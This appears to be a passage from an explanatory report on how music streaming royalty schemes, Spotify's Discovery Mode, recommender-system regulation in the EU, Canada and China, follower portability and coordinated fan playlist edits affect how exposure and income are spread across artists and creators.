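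Averages also hide large differences between artists. A study by Pro Musik, a German musicians' association, estimated that 29.3 percent of artists would gain 40 percent or more and 38.8 percent would lose more than 40 percent, according to Music 3.0's *User-Centric Streaming Royalties Might Not Work As Well As Everyone Thinks*. The blog says the remaining third would see no change, but the figures show only that their income would change by less than 40 percent.

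These calculations assume nobody reacts to the new rule. Duke Fuqua's *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?* describes a model in which artists can leave a service and sell to their fans directly. In this model, if some artists are extremely popular with heavy listeners, the service does better with pooled payment, and user-centric payment might not be sustainable. French rights holders worried that services could steer plays through their recommendations, and CNM (2021) called for further study of this because the industry had no agreed way to separate recommended plays from others.

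User-centric payment has a clearer advantage against fraudsters who generate fake plays from their own accounts. Even *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026), which defends pooled payment, accepts that an artist with unlimited fake plays could take nearly all the royalties. Suppose a fraudster opens a third account, which adds $10 to Ana and Ben's pool, and uses software to play one track 9,000 times. The track gets $27 of the $30 under pooled payment, but only the fraudster's own $10 under user-centric payment. Fraudsters could instead break into the accounts of people who rarely listen, where a few fake plays would capture most of a subscription.

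SoundCloud, a music service popular with independent musicians, introduced user-centric payment in 2021. According to Pollack Media's *Will SoundCloud’s Fan-Centric Royalties Spark Wider Change?*, it at first covered only independent artists who used two of SoundCloud's own distribution services. Such a limited launch can't show how small artists would fare if a large service switched completely.

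### Plays that count double

Deezer once campaigned for user-centric payment, but in September 2023 it announced an "artist-centric" scheme with Universal Music, the largest record company. The scheme keeps the pool but gives some plays more weight. A play counts double if the artist has at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners, and double again if the listener chose the song.

Under such a scheme, a newcomer below the threshold whose listeners come from recommendations earns a quarter as much per play as an established act whose fans search for its songs. The industry blog post *Streaming payment models* notes that artists receive less when their songs play in an algorithmic playlist. If a service with this scheme changed its ranking to help newcomers, the additional plays would bring them less money than under ordinary pooled payment. Europe's independent labels object to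 such schemes, and their association, IMPALA, titled its 2025 report on them *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry*.

### Accepting less money for more exposure

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels accept lower royalties in return for a better chance of being recommended. They choose songs for the algorithm to favour in Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix (listed in Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*). They pay nothing in advance. Spotify takes a 30 percent commission on the recording royalties from plays in those places, according to *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ*, a help page from the music distributor Proton.

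At $4 per thousand plays, 10,000 such plays earn $40, or $28 after the commission. A song needs about 14,300 plays, 43 percent more, to earn the same $40. It may get those extra plays when few songs take part. If every song competing for a place takes part, none gains an advantage and all earn 30 percent less per play.

The smallest artists can't use Spotify's Discovery Mode. Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode* lists requirements that include at least 25,000 monthly listeners, three eligible tracks, and at least 20 plays of the chosen track in the previous 28 days in the parts of Spotify where Discovery Mode applies. An artist with 5,000 monthly listeners has to compete there against songs that Spotify favours.

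Spotify (2021) defended Discovery Mode to members of Congress as an optional tool, comparable to a paid advertising campaign. In a statement quoted by Rolling Stone India, the company said that Discovery Mode "doesn't buy plays", doesn't affect playlists chosen by editors, and is clearly disclosed.

Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber in the United States, sued Spotify in November 2025. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), compares Discovery Mode to payola, the secret payments that record companies once made to radio stations. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept hearing stars such as Drake and Justin Bieber. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because she had accepted Spotify's terms, and dismissed the claims she had made on behalf of other users, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration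 in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. He didn't decide whether Discovery Mode misleads listeners. In June, a law firm began collecting individual claims from other users, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), but it has since stopped taking new clients.

Texas may get further, because Spotify's terms don't bind the state. On 22 April 2026 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, formally demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about undisclosed deals to promote songs. The law firm Benesch (2026) warned clients that regulators could look next at paid rankings in other industries. Both disputes are about whether listeners know of the payments, so a service could settle them by labelling promoted songs while keeping the 25,000-listener minimum.

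### What ranking law requires

The main laws on recommender systems in the EU, Canada and China mostly require platforms to explain their systems and give users a choice. They don't limit how much exposure a few creators can receive.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. They must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

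The option of a feed without profiling could make skew worse for the people who choose it. Such a feed can list the most popular items or show the newest first, and the Netflix model and the simulation by Morini and colleagues suggest that both can concentrate attention more than personalised recommendations do. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop resetting users' choice. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case to give users more control, and the law does not require the resulting feed to be better for small creators.

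The Digital Services Act also gives creators some direct rights. Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules must tell the person who posted it and give reasons. Article 20 lets that person complain to the platform, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. None of these rights helps with the usual problem for small creators, which is that their videos rank low because the system predicts few people will watch them.

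A 2019 EU regulation requires platforms to tell business users the main parameters that determine ranking and how payment can affect it. It covers services that help businesses sell to consumers, so it fits a musician with an online shop better than a video maker who earns only a share of advertising revenue. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

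Creators still want more transparency about recommendation algorithms, which was one of the main concerns in YouTube's survey of 20,000 creators across the EU (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube shares insight into EU creator concerns*). Strauss and colleagues want platforms to disclose how much weight they give to past views and likes and how they choose new content to show. Creators would learn far more from this than from a general list of parameters, but it could also help people manipulate the system.

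EU law may help research more than creators' incomes. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society. Recommendation skew isn't one of the risks listed in the law, so a researcher would have to connect it to one that is, such as harm to media pluralism. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine also covered X's paid verification badges and advertising records, but not its ranking.

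Canada's law goes further, because it addresses the results of recommendations. *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* (Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues, 2024) defines discoverability as the likelihood that people will interact with content, and traces the idea's prominence in cultural policy to Canada. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 requires online services to promote and recommend Canadian programmes and to ensure that people can discover these programmes through the services' selection methods. But the regulator can't order a service to use a particular algorithm, and the government has told it not to impose requirements concerning social media creators' programmes. The duty also depends on nationality and language, not audience size, so a service could promote Canadian music by recommending more Canadian stars.

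China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to publish the basic principles of their systems and let users turn off personalised recommendations. They also prohibit manipulating trending lists and encourage companies to avoid showing people clusters of similar content. From November 2024 to February 2025, the internet regulator ran a campaign against repetitive feeds and manipulated lists, among other practices. Less repetition gives each person more varied videos, but those videos can still all come from the same few stars.

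### Taking followers along

A creator who leaves YouTube for another platform usually has to build a new audience there. Strauss and colleagues argue that creators would have a stronger position if platforms used shared, open technical standards that let creators take their followers with them. Mastodon and Bluesky, two smaller social networks, already let people move between providers on the same network and keep their followers. In 2025, Utah's legislature passed a law requiring social media companies to let users transfer their data, including their connections.

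Strauss and colleagues expect this to do more for the lowest earners than competition alone. Competition between platforms has raised total payments to creators, but platforms bid hardest for stars. In the earlier example, the star earned $10,000 and 99 other creators earned about $101 each. If a rival's offer forces the platform to pay the star another $5,000, total earnings rise by a quarter and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.49 to 0.59, but the other 99 creators earn the same as before.

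Portable followers could have a similar effect. A star with 5 million followers could credibly threaten to take them elsewhere, while a platform would lose little if a creator with 800 left. The small creator would still benefit from not having to start again from zero. That benefit depends on the new platform showing posts to the creator's followers, and feeds have been shifting towards posts from accounts that people don't follow.

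### Fans who rearrange their playlists

More than 28,000 artists signed the Justice at Spotify campaign by the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers, which called for more transparency and fairer payment. The union also supported the Living Wage for Musicians Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024 but not passed. It would pay artists from a fund raised by a new charge on streaming services. A cap on each track's monthly payment from the fund would directly limit skew in earnings.

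Fans can try to influence the algorithm through the data it learns from. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested this on a system that Deezer used to suggest songs to add to a playlist. They trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States made between 2010 and 2017. On this data, 80 percent of its recommendations went to 10 percent of artists.

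The system learns which songs tend to follow which. In the experiment, each fan added the same new song to one playlist, and the group chose its position by one of two methods:

- **After a rare song.** Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared in only one playlist, so the system had little other evidence about what should come next.
- **Before a popular song.** The songs that lead up to the same hit tend to be similar, so many fans could influence the system's predictions for one kind of playlist.

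Baumann and Mendler-Dünner divided the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommended the song by the share of playlists that the fans controlled. When fans controlled about 200 playlists, or 0.02 percent, and placed the song after a rare one, this ratio was about 23, so the system recommended the song for about 46 of every 10,000 other playlists. When the same number of fans put it in a random position, the system never recommended it. Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached a ratio of up to 25. The other method needed larger groups and reached a ratio of about 10 at 2 percent of playlists.

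To use the first method, fans need to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from Spotify's public play counts for 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years old. A group with 1 percent of playlists still achieved more than 85 percent of the effect it would have had with perfect information.

Recommendations for other listeners were almost as accurate as before. The song displaced songs at every level of popularity, so some of the artists who lost places were also small, though no single artist lost much.

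The test measured recommendations rather than plays, and it didn't involve a live service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the possible benefit with a song whose income rises from $40 to $1,000, but this assumes that plays rise 25-fold along with the measured ratio. On a real service, listeners might skip the song, and the company could treat the coordinated changes as manipulation and ignore them. The effect might also shrink if many groups of fans used the method at once, because they would compete for the same recommendation slots.

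Popular artists could also have their fans coordinate playlist changes, as Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge. Sixty fans may be enough to help an unknown band while no other fans are doing the same, but a star's fans could change thousands of playlists in a day.
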